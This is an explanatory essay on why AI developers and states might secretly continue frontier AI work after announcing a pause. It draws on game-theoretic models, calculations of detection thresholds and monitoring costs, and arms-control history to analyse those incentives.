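# Why a pause in a technology programme may be followed by concealed continuation: incentives facing developers and states

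## What counts as a pause and what counts as concealed continuation

A pause is an announced halt to a defined part of a technology programme, for a set time or until a stated condition is met. States have announced pauses in weapons programmes, and AI companies have announced pauses in developing frontier AI, which covers the most capable AI systems at a given date and the work to surpass them. Concealed continuation means doing work that a pause forbids while claiming or implying that the work has stopped.

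A developer or a state may sincerely want everyone to stop and still gain by continuing itself. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would need coordination. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he wished the world had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. The moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, in the newsletter Transformer, reported that Hassabis, asked in another session whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, replied "I think so".

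Remarks like these are not pauses, and neither is the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for slowing development. Fortune (2026) noted that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told the magazine that the many signatories he had talked to do not want a pause. A developer that keeps working before anyone has announced a halt breaks no promise and has nothing to conceal.

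### Who orders a pause, and what it stops

Most proposals for restraint in AI target compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI systems. Training uses compute to build a new model or improve an old one. Inference means running a trained model, for example to serve customers.

A developer can halt its own work, as AI companies did in 2026, or several developers can agree to halt together. A legislature can order a halt, and states can bind one another by treaty. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a scheme short of a treaty, in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software. If a model fails, its developer halts work on it, the other developers learn of the failure and halt work on similar models, and nobody resumes until the models meet certain safety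 thresholds. The scheme has four versions: developers take part voluntarily, under public pressure alone; they agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions; they all hire one auditor to test their models; or the law requires them to test and pause.

The versions differ most in what happens to a developer that does not stop. By default nobody monitors or enforces a voluntary pause, though a developer can set up a whistleblower programme or let an outside body read documents and interview staff. A binding contract adds liability for breach, and a statute would probably add fines. Developers who agree among themselves also risk violating antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett count among the main obstacles. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about the legal route. It argues that the US government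 could already require companies to slow down with little setup time, although some of its proposals may need Congress.

A treaty does not necessarily bind more tightly than these. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement among the NATO states and China that caps the compute a developer may use to train an AI system, and assumes that no signatory can switch off another's machines. Great powers would then face only minor material penalties for breaking the agreement, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. A company that broke a domestic statute might face worse consequences.

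Pauses also differ in what they stop. Alaga and Schuett want a developer whose model fails to halt four activities:

- development, which covers current and scheduled training runs and the fine-tuning of the failed model;
- deployment, the release of that model or of similar ones;
- access to similar models already on the market, which a developer cannot withdraw once it has published a model for anyone to download;
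- publication of related research, and arguably the research itself, though on this last point the two are less certain.

A government could limit compute supply by halting the construction of data centres or restricting the supply of chips. The AI Futures Project names compute supply as a possible target of a pacing rule, but none of its four main proposals limits it. A halt to training can therefore run its full term while data centres are built for the next training run.

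### What each rule leaves running

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) sets out six rules for slowing an AI laboratory, most of them from the AI Futures Project, and lists what a regulator would have to observe for each. Gan models a laboratory that divides its compute among inference for customers, capability research (which produces stronger models) and safety research (which makes models less likely to cause harm). At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent respectively. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real laboratory.

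| Rule | What it restricts | What continues | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all inference | Capability and safety research both get no compute | Service to customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety | Dedicated capability research stops | Service to customers, and safety research with the freed compute | That capability research has stopped and that "safety" compute does safety research |
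| Compute floors | Customers and safety research get minimum shares | Capability research on the remainder | How the laboratory classifies its compute; its published safety research |
| R&D-model lag | Capability research may use only models of a certain age | Capability research with older models | Which model the researchers use |
| Safety floor | Some customer compute moves to safety research | Capability research, unchanged | How the laboratory classifies its compute; its published safety research |
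| Risk ceiling | The monthly risk of catastrophe may not exceed a cap | Development at whatever pace the cap allows | The risk itself, as third parties assess it |

Only the two rules with "pause" in their names halt capability research. Compute floors allow it to continue slowly, so a laboratory that goes on building stronger models under them may be complying. The AI Futures Project's example reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Evidence that such work is under way does not by itself show that a laboratory has broken the rule.

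Of the two kinds of real pause, sending all compute to customers is easier for a regulator to check, because outsiders can detect the difference between training and inference. But the laboratory learns little from it. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge accumulates at half its usual speed during such a pause, and at about 2.2 times its usual speed if the freed compute goes to safety researchers instead. The second kind of pause is harder to inspect, because safety research resembles capability research far more than inference resembles training. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. It proposes that companies publish nearly everything they do with their safety compute, so that a company which used it to build better models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

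Even the strictest of these rules does not freeze a programme. The AI Futures Project points out that engineers would still find ways to run models more efficiently during an all-inference pause. Gan distinguishes the risk of training a stronger model, which ends when training ends, from the risk of having the present model in use, which continues every month. The stock of compute also keeps growing. In the scenario it doubles every six months, so a laboratory that waits a year has four times as much as when it stopped, and can then follow its original research path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Finke argues that a treaty cap on training compute does not halt progress, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms continue to improve the models. Improvement during a pause is therefore weak evidence that anyone has cheated.

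Gan assumes throughout that the laboratory follows the rule, so the results cover only what a rule can achieve under that assumption. Whether the laboratory would follow it is a separate question.

### Four kinds of conduct after an announcement

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, announces that for six months it will not train any model more capable than its current best. It exempts customer service and safety testing.

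In the second month, Larkfield's engineers cut the cost of running the current model by a third. This is permitted adjacent work, because the announcement did not cover it. Rivals may still resent it, since it brings in money and experience that will be useful later.

Suppose instead that a competitor releases a stronger model in the fourth month, and Larkfield publishes a notice that it will start training a successor the following week. This is open resumption. Larkfield may have broken its word, but it has deceived nobody, and its rivals can respond at once. Treaties commonly allow such exits. Finke surveyed the termination terms of agreements including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found that they mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has met its goal. For an AI agreement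 he recommends four months' notice, roughly the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, to give signatories time to stay ahead if an outsider starts to build. An open exit can still be disputed. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Preparation to resume quickly looks more suspicious. Larkfield orders new chips in the third month and draws up a training plan for the first day after the pause. It has trained nothing and has kept to the terms of the pause. Finke expects developers to prepare like this when they are confident that a fixed-term agreement will lapse. He suggests that the signatories might have to extend the agreement's limits to cover such preparation, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. After such an amendment, the same chip order could be a breach.

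In the last variant, Larkfield begins training the successor in the second month, and its chief executive tells a parliamentary committee that the pause is holding. This is concealed continuation, and it would still be so if the chief executive had said nothing and not withdrawn the original announcement, because that announcement implies that the work has stopped. If the secret work gives Larkfield a decisive advantage before its rivals respond, it is also a breakout.

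An accuser must therefore show that the work fell within the halt and that the party represented it as stopped. Vague terms make the first difficult to show. Alaga and Schuett ask developers to pause work on "similar" models and suggest that similarity might depend on architecture, size, training data or compute, but they leave the measure and the threshold to later research. Engineers could disagree in good faith about whether the pause covers a given training run, and a dishonest manager could use that disagreement as an excuse to continue it.

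### Why a sincere party may still carry on

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe Larkfield's position. A payoff is the value of an outcome to one party, counting its gains, costs and risks. Suppose Larkfield has one rival, Orrin, and each must decide whether to stop or carry on. Both would rather stop together than race, because racing is expensive and dangerous. But each would most like to carry on while the other stops, and dreads being the only one to stop.

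Larkfield does better by carrying on whatever Orrin does, because it gains a lead if Orrin stops and avoids falling behind if Orrin carries on. Orrin reasons in the same way, so both race, though both would prefer a common halt. A game with these incentives is called a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone.

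The game changes if each developer is so afraid of the technology that it would rather see both stop than win the race. Larkfield then does best to stop if Orrin stops, but still does best to race if Orrin races. There are two equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on how far each trusts the other to stop. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

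Transformer described the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but their words fit an assurance game equally well, because someone in either position would endorse a pause that everybody joined. The difference would appear only once the pause had begun, when a party in the dilemma would have a reason to cheat but a party in the assurance game would not, provided it trusted the others.

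The distinction affects whether a promise to stop is a credible commitment, meaning one that the promiser will still find it best to keep when the time comes. In the dilemma, Larkfield's promise is not credible, even if Larkfield strongly favours a general halt, unless something outside the game changes its payoffs. The usual candidate is monitoring, which means gathering any information on whether a party is keeping a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper on pauses between two countries, Gan (2026) finds that both gain from mutual restraint but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Sufficient monitoring can remove that incentive if it does not cost more than either country gains by cooperating. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even then, so the countries have moved from something like the dilemma to something like the assurance game, and they still have to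 trust each other enough to begin.

Larkfield can stop, carry on openly, or announce that it has stopped and carry on in secret. It would most like to advance alone, but Orrin will hold back only while it believes that Larkfield is holding back too. If Larkfield carried on openly, Orrin would have no reason to hold back.

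## Competitive pressure and the gain from advancing while a rival stands still

Secrecy would let Larkfield advance while Orrin stands still. The gain from this depends on the value of getting ahead and the danger of trying. In the preprint *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assigns illustrative numbers to both for two countries that must decide whether to keep a pause. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, but the example shows how the parts of the incentive combine.

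### What each outcome is worth

In this model, a country that avoids catastrophe gets 1 for surviving and up to 4 more for strategic control. A country that advances while its rival does not gets all 4, and the rival gets none. If both pause or both advance, each gets 2. A catastrophe destroys all this value for both countries. Its probability is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing the technology lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

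The payoff is the value multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus the cost.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Unanswered breakout: it advances, the rival pauses | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Open race: both advance | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
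| Waiting: it pauses, the rival advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that advances gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival also advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and get 1.0 each, when they would each have got 2.5 if both had paused.

A country that breaks out gains 0.7. Taking the rival's half of strategic control is worth 1.6, after allowing for the 20 percent chance of catastrophe. But the country also puts what it already had at greater risk, a loss of 0.3, and spends 0.6 more on development. Its rival drops from 2.5 to 0.6. Together the two countries are 1.2 worse off, but the country that breaks out has no reason to count its rival's loss.

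### Why an open breach does not tempt

A country gets the 3.2 only if its rival stands still to the end. If the rival learns of the breach in time, it can keep waiting, which is worth 0.6 to it, or restart its own programme, which is worth 1.0. Restarting recovers half of strategic control, which adds 1.2 after allowing for the danger of a race, but extra development costs and extra risk to the rival's survival subtract 0.8. The rival therefore restarts, and the country that broke the pause also gets 1.0.

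Gan's game includes only breaches that begin in secret, but an open breach is equivalent to one that the rival discovers on the first day. Its payoff is 1.0, compared with 2.5 for keeping the pause. Concealed continuation has a payoff of 3.2 if the rival does not find out in time. A country with these payoffs has no reason to break the pause openly, but it has a reason to break it secretly if it thinks timely detection is unlikely enough.

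Gan simplifies the response by assuming that a rival that finds out in time regains an equal position, and one that finds out late regains nothing. A real rival would need weeks or months to restart, so an open breach would give the violator a head start and might be worth more than 1.0. But it would have to be worth more than 2.5 to tempt anyone.

*Against an AI Research Moratorium*, a 2023 forum post attacking the proposal for a six-month halt, used the same reasoning without numbers. It warned that groups competing for power would "stealth-defect", or continue in secret. It predicted a covert arms race in which the most secretive groups would get the most powerful AI first, and said development was unlikely to slow much.

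Gan's payoffs support the claim about temptation, but the prediction that a moratorium would hardly slow anything is weaker. One reply to the post pointed out that if the three leading laboratories stop and the fourth carries on in secret, the fourth still has to make up their lead, and secrecy will slow it down. Another pointed out that the managers of a secret project need people who can do the work and will not reveal it, but cannot ask whether someone is trustworthy without giving the project away. These difficulties can be added to the cost of development in the table. Breakout beats cooperation by 0.7, so secrecy would remove the temptation if it raised that cost from 0.8 to more than 1.5.

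### How dangerous a lone programme has to be

The order of the payoffs also depends on the chance that a lone secret programme ends in catastrophe. Nobody knows this chance, but Gan sets it at 20 percent. If the other inputs stay the same, each additional percentage point lowers the payoff of breakout by 0.05. At 34 percent, breakout and cooperation both have a payoff of 2.5. Above that, a country does better by keeping the pause, even if it could be certain that its secret programme would go undetected.

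At a risk of 40 percent, breakout is worth 2.2 and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.4. Pausing is now the better response to a rival that pauses (2.5 against 2.2), but advancing is still the better response to one that advances (1.0 against 0.4), so the dilemma has become an assurance game. The threshold rises with the value of strategic control. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, breakout remains better than a mutual pause until the risk reaches about 43 percent.

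A secret programme might be more dangerous than an open one. *Against an AI Research Moratorium* drew on the history of software to argue that developers who work in secret are slower and make more persistent mistakes. But a country advancing alone has less need to hurry than one in a race, which is a reason to estimate its risk at below the 40 percent of an open race. Nobody has measured either effect for frontier AI.

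States that fear AI enough to accept a strict pause may still have reason to cheat on it, because the more they fear AI, the lower the level at which they will stop development. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts. If they feared AI more, they might stop well short of that level, where going a little further would be less dangerous. A state that secretly went a little further would then add only a little risk, part of which would fall on its rival, and might gain some power over that rival.

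Gan's game does not cover smaller breaches, because a country in it either pauses completely or commits to a full programme, and the 34 percent threshold applies to the full programme. Whether a smaller breach would benefit a state depends on whether a modest lead brings any useful power. If only a large leap brings strategic control, a cheating state has to accept the danger of a large leap, and fear of AI does much more to protect the pause.

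### Which game AI resembles

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, disputes the view that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that this view tacitly assumes that losing control of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, would harm a state less than winning the race would benefit it. A missile mainly threatens the adversary, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would also threaten the state that built it. The essay contrasts superintelligence with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists understood how their weapon worked and expected it to devastate the target. A superintelligence could work as designed and still endanger its makers. If a state thinks the harm from losing control would be great enough, a moratorium is in its own interest.

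The essay summarises a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The model measures the cost of that catastrophe against the benefit of a safe win and, unlike many models of arms races, allows the cost to be the larger of the two. Four situations can result:

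- In "preemption", both states race. This is most likely when they are nearly level and value the first-mover advantage more than they fear catastrophe, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In "trust", the states are in an assurance game.
- In "safe harmony", both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause.
- In "subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

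States are less likely to preempt when they expect a catastrophe to do more harm or when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also makes preemption less likely, because neither state can be confident of winning a rush to build it first.

In this model, a state that races while its rival pauses faces no response, which is the best result concealment could bring. If a state would still rather pause, it has no reason to race in secret or in the open. This holds only if both states expect racing to do them enough harm that they prefer to pause. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that they probably do not yet, because current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest that the major powers still see more to gain from racing than to lose. Its evidence that the perceived harm is rising consists mostly of open letters,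 opinion polls and new safety institutes. These show that people are worried, but they are weak evidence of what a government would do if it could win unobserved. A reader who commented on the essay questioned the idea of a race, arguing that China mainly wants cheap models in wide use. If that is right, winning is worth less to China than people usually assume.

Restraint can also be an equilibrium among parties that care only about their profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady but slower rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm "paces" when it advances only as fast as safety does. Each firm can see the other's progress and change its own speed at any time.

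The result depends on how the risk compares with the growth in profits that racing brings. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits rise with its own capability, β the rate at which they fall with its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm's own speed contributes (1 − g)α to the growth of its profits, whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single effective hazard rate and compare it with these two amounts:

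| Effective hazard rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the two amounts | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at all times is not |

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a leader that slows down while its rival never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. This small difference is enough to keep a race going once both firms expect one.

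Below the lower amount, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and have no common interest in restraint, though restraint may be in everyone else's interest. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses that a disaster would cause outside the industry.

Between the two amounts, the situation resembles an assurance game only because the firms can see each other. Each holds back because the other would notice a breach and start racing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm can race unseen throughout that delay and gain a lasting lead. If racing is still the better response to a rival that races, pacing then survives only when the delay is short enough. Above the upper amount, pacing survives any delay because the risk outweighs what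 a firm gains from its own speed, even before its rival reacts. Hidden progress can therefore undermine pacing in the middle range, where firms would like to pace but could still gain from a head start.

### Why the least worried party is the most tempted

These models mostly assume that both parties see the same danger, but real parties disagree. Suppose, using Gan's payoffs, that Larkfield puts the risk of a lone secret programme at 20 percent and Orrin puts it at 40 percent. Both prefer a common pause to a race, so both may sign the agreement sincerely. Orrin is in an assurance game. It expects 2.5 from cooperating and 2.2 from breaking out, so it keeps the pause if it trusts Larkfield. Larkfield is in a dilemma, because it expects 3.2 from breaking out and is tempted to do so from the first day.

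Larkfield's belief does not make its programme safer. If several developers have signed and their estimates of the risk are scattered around its true level, the one with the lowest estimate has the strongest motive to cheat and has probably underestimated the danger.

Two people who replied to *Against an AI Research Moratorium* debated an analogy in which people push a bus full of children towards a precipice. The first said that anyone earning money by pushing would stop as soon as they understood what they were doing. The second answered that fog hides the precipice, that most of the other pushers seem to doubt it is there, that one person is enough to keep the bus moving, and that people can pretend to have stopped. A pause by those who see the danger therefore does little to stop someone who doesn't see it.

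A weak competitive position increases the temptation to break out. Gan considers a case in which an open race would give the leading country 55 percent of strategic control and the follower 45 percent. By the same arithmetic as before, cooperation is now worth 2.68 to the leader and 2.32 to the follower, while breakout is still worth 3.2 to either, so the follower gains 0.88 by breaking out and the leader 0.52. In the "subversion" case that Roussel and colleagues describe, the laggard also benefits because its rival has slowed down out of caution.

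That caution can also weaken the threat to restart. In Gan's table, the rival responds to a breach by racing because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. Racing is worth less as it becomes more dangerous. With the other inputs unchanged, the rival does better to wait once the catastrophe risk of an open race exceeds about 53 percent. Breakout is then worth 3.2 even in full view, so the party that breaks out has no need to hide. Gan finds a case of this using the risks from the simulated scenario, where an open race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would not respond to a breach until about six months of safety research had made a race more survivable.

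### What the commercial prize adds for companies

Companies compete for customers and market position, and a lead in AI may decide who gets them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), another preprint, models three laboratories during a takeoff period, which begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. The table compares the race with two alternatives: a common rule that sets one share for all three laboratories to maximise their joint payoff, and a race in which speed does not affect who wins the prize.

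| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an AI Futures Project scenario, then adjusted the value of arriving early until three racing laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research. The model therefore calculates how strong each motive would have to be if companies raced this fast, and does not predict that they will.

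A laboratory that is following the common rule would gain 2.75 percent of its payoff by finishing a month sooner. Getting its rewards earlier accounts for 0.25 percent. The other 2.5 percent is the marginal gain from a better chance of winning the prize, which Gan sets at half of the industry's final value. A laboratory a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time instead of one third. The added danger from speeding up alone reduces the laboratory's payoff by about 0.08 percent and also harms its two rivals. This is a third of the roughly 0.25 percent that each would lose if all three finished a month sooner.

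Most of that gain comes at the expense of the other two laboratories, since the prize stays the same size however fast they all go. When all three slow down together, none loses its chance of winning. Every laboratory may therefore benefit from a common rule and still want to get round it. Gan's calculation involves no promises or concealment, but it holds the rivals' speed fixed. A laboratory bound by a real agreement could count on its rivals not speeding up only while they did not know what it was doing.

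The share of the danger attributable to the prize for speed depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is about 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If each laboratory first had to count all the danger it adds, including the danger to its rivals, the probability would fall to 33 percent with the prize still in place, and the prize would account for only 39 percent of the reduction under a common rule. The average of the two orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

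Safety requirements alone do not remove the motive to hurry. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan tests a much stricter rule that makes every laboratory spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research. The laboratories then put the remaining 75 percent into capability research because the work has become less dangerous. The probability of catastrophe is still 53.6 percent.

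Publishing all capability findings would do more, because if every laboratory released them at once, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. *Against an AI Research Moratorium* had proposed a similar alternative to a halt, in which all code and training data would be open and concealment would be a crime. One reader replied that a secret developer could combine its own discoveries with everyone else's published work. Gan accepts that laboratories would again have a reason to speed up if research were kept private, and the model leaves out the foreign rivals who would read what they published.

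## How much detection it takes to make keeping the pause worthwhile

In Gan's two-country example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to a country. Cheating in secret is worth 3.2 if the rival does not find out in time and 1.0, the value of an open race, if it does. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p on average. This equals 2.5 when

p = (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 0.32.

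A country does better by keeping the pause if it expects a more than 32 percent chance of being caught cheating. The threshold is this low because a country that is caught ends up 1.5 below the value of cooperation, while one that cheats undetected ends up only 0.7 above it.

The figure depends on the payoffs assumed, which are illustrative. If strategic control is worth 8 instead of 4, the same calculation gives 50 percent. If a lone secret programme has a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 20 percent, it gives 12 percent.

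Even when the chance of detection should be high enough to deter a breakout, a country might misjudge its chances, or want control more than its rival supposed, and try anyway. With detection at 32 percent, it would succeed 68 percent of the time.

### Findings have to come in time

Only detection within the response window counts. This is the time between the start of a secret advance and the point at which a response comes too late. Gan assumes that monitors who face a secret programme find proof of it at random moments, at an average rate of m findings a month. Their chance of finding it within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. Setting this equal to the 32 percent threshold gives the lowest rate that deters:

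m = ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

With a window of 12 months, the monitors need a detection rate of about 0.032 a month to make keeping the pause worthwhile. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, but they would have a 32 percent chance of finding it in the first 12 months. If the window is half as long, they need twice the rate.

A country that wants protection as well as deterrence needs much more detection. The monitors need 0.19 findings a month, six times the deterrent rate, to hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent over the same 12 months.

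Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the pause is worth to it. In the example, each country's bill is 27 times the monthly rate of findings. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than an open race, so each will pay for at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if this limit is at least as high as the rate needed to deter a breakout, which requires a window of at least 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

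Even if the countries bought all the monitoring they were willing to pay for, a breakout begun at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time, so they could not meet the 10 percent standard even on the first day.

### Growing compute shortens the window

Gan considers two countries, one six months behind the other. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source runs out as the gap closes. The follower would therefore need 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan treats these 12 months as the time in which the leader can still respond to a secret advance by the follower.

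While both countries keep the pause, the capability gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and in the scenario their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has more compute than one that starts on the first day, so it closes the gap in less time.

| Month of the pause | Follower's window, in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for them |
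|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so both countries would still fund the pause at month 18 but would refuse to at month 24, with the change coming at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter a breakout, but neither country would want to fund them.

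A treaty that sets one detection deadline for its whole term has the same problem. Suppose it requires monitors to find any breach within 12 months, which is soon enough if the follower starts cheating on the first day. If the follower starts at month 12 and the monitors find out ten months later, the monitors have met the deadline, but by then the follower has already overtaken the leader, more than a month earlier.

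Gan recalculates the date under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
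| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |
| The agreement commits both to the same safety research | 25.5 |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the follower would need longer to catch up than the time left in the pause, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

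A pause is hardest to keep worthwhile when the rivals are nearly equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader relies on its own research instead of borrowed ideas and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for the pause to begin, but the follower's window would fall below that within a year. If the two countries are level when they stop, any secret advance immediately puts the one that cheats ahead, and the window depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive.

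Shared safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less incentive to break out and is willing to pay more for monitoring.

These dates are not predictions of how long a real pause would last. Gan assumes that findings are always true and public, and counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not any secrets that inspectors might learn. Gan also uses a fixed 12-month window for the leader's own temptation. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

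The assumption about overtaking matters even more. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that pauses for all 36 months. But the leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Overtaking the leader is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use it against its rival before either had built such AI.

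The direction of the change is better supported than the dates, because every variant that starts with a window has a shorter one by month 24. The window shrinks because compute grows, so this result would not apply to a pause that also stopped the countries from adding chips.

### A finding deters only if someone acts on it

The payoff of 1.0 for a cheat who is caught assumes that the rival always restarts its own programme. If the rival restarts after only half of all timely findings, the monitors need a 64 percent chance of detection to deter a breakout. If it restarts after less than 32 percent of them, even certain detection does not deter a breakout.

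In a 1960 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the American strategist Fred Iklé examined why the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The superpowers were then debating how to detect nuclear tests, and Iklé later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In a 1961 Foreign Affairs article, *After Detection – What?*, he argued that good inspection will not deter a state that thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction to its violation.

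*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes the responses to a detected violation that Iklé considered. Restorative measures return the military situation to what it was before the agreement. Iklé thought these a weak deterrent because a violator gains if it gets away with cheating and is no worse off than before if it is caught.

Gan's restart is a restorative measure, yet it deters, because both countries in the example value the pause far above the race that would follow. Iklé's description better fits a state that sees little difference between the pause and the race. If the pause is worth 1.2 to that state instead of 2.5, and the other payoffs stay the same, the chance of detection must exceed 91 percent to deter it.

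Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than it would have been without an agreement. If sanctions cut a caught cheat's payoff from 1.0 to zero, the threshold in the main example would fall from 32 to 22 percent. But punishment also burdens the punisher. Iklé wrote that states wishing to prevent violations must show they are ready for a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and the risk of sharper military competition. He expected economic and political sanctions to be hard to sustain because they could endanger the injured state's other policies, and he had little faith in world opinion because people soon forget violations.

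By 2001, Roberts notes, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling suspected breaches. But when a treaty has many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them, and the others may not care enough to help enforce the treaty. Middle Eastern states, for example, had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments may also prefer disputing the evidence to acting on it. A pause among many states could therefore deter cheating less than a pause between two, even if it were better monitored.

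Even a determined rival has to ask whether responding is worth the danger. Gan's condition for a restart is

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

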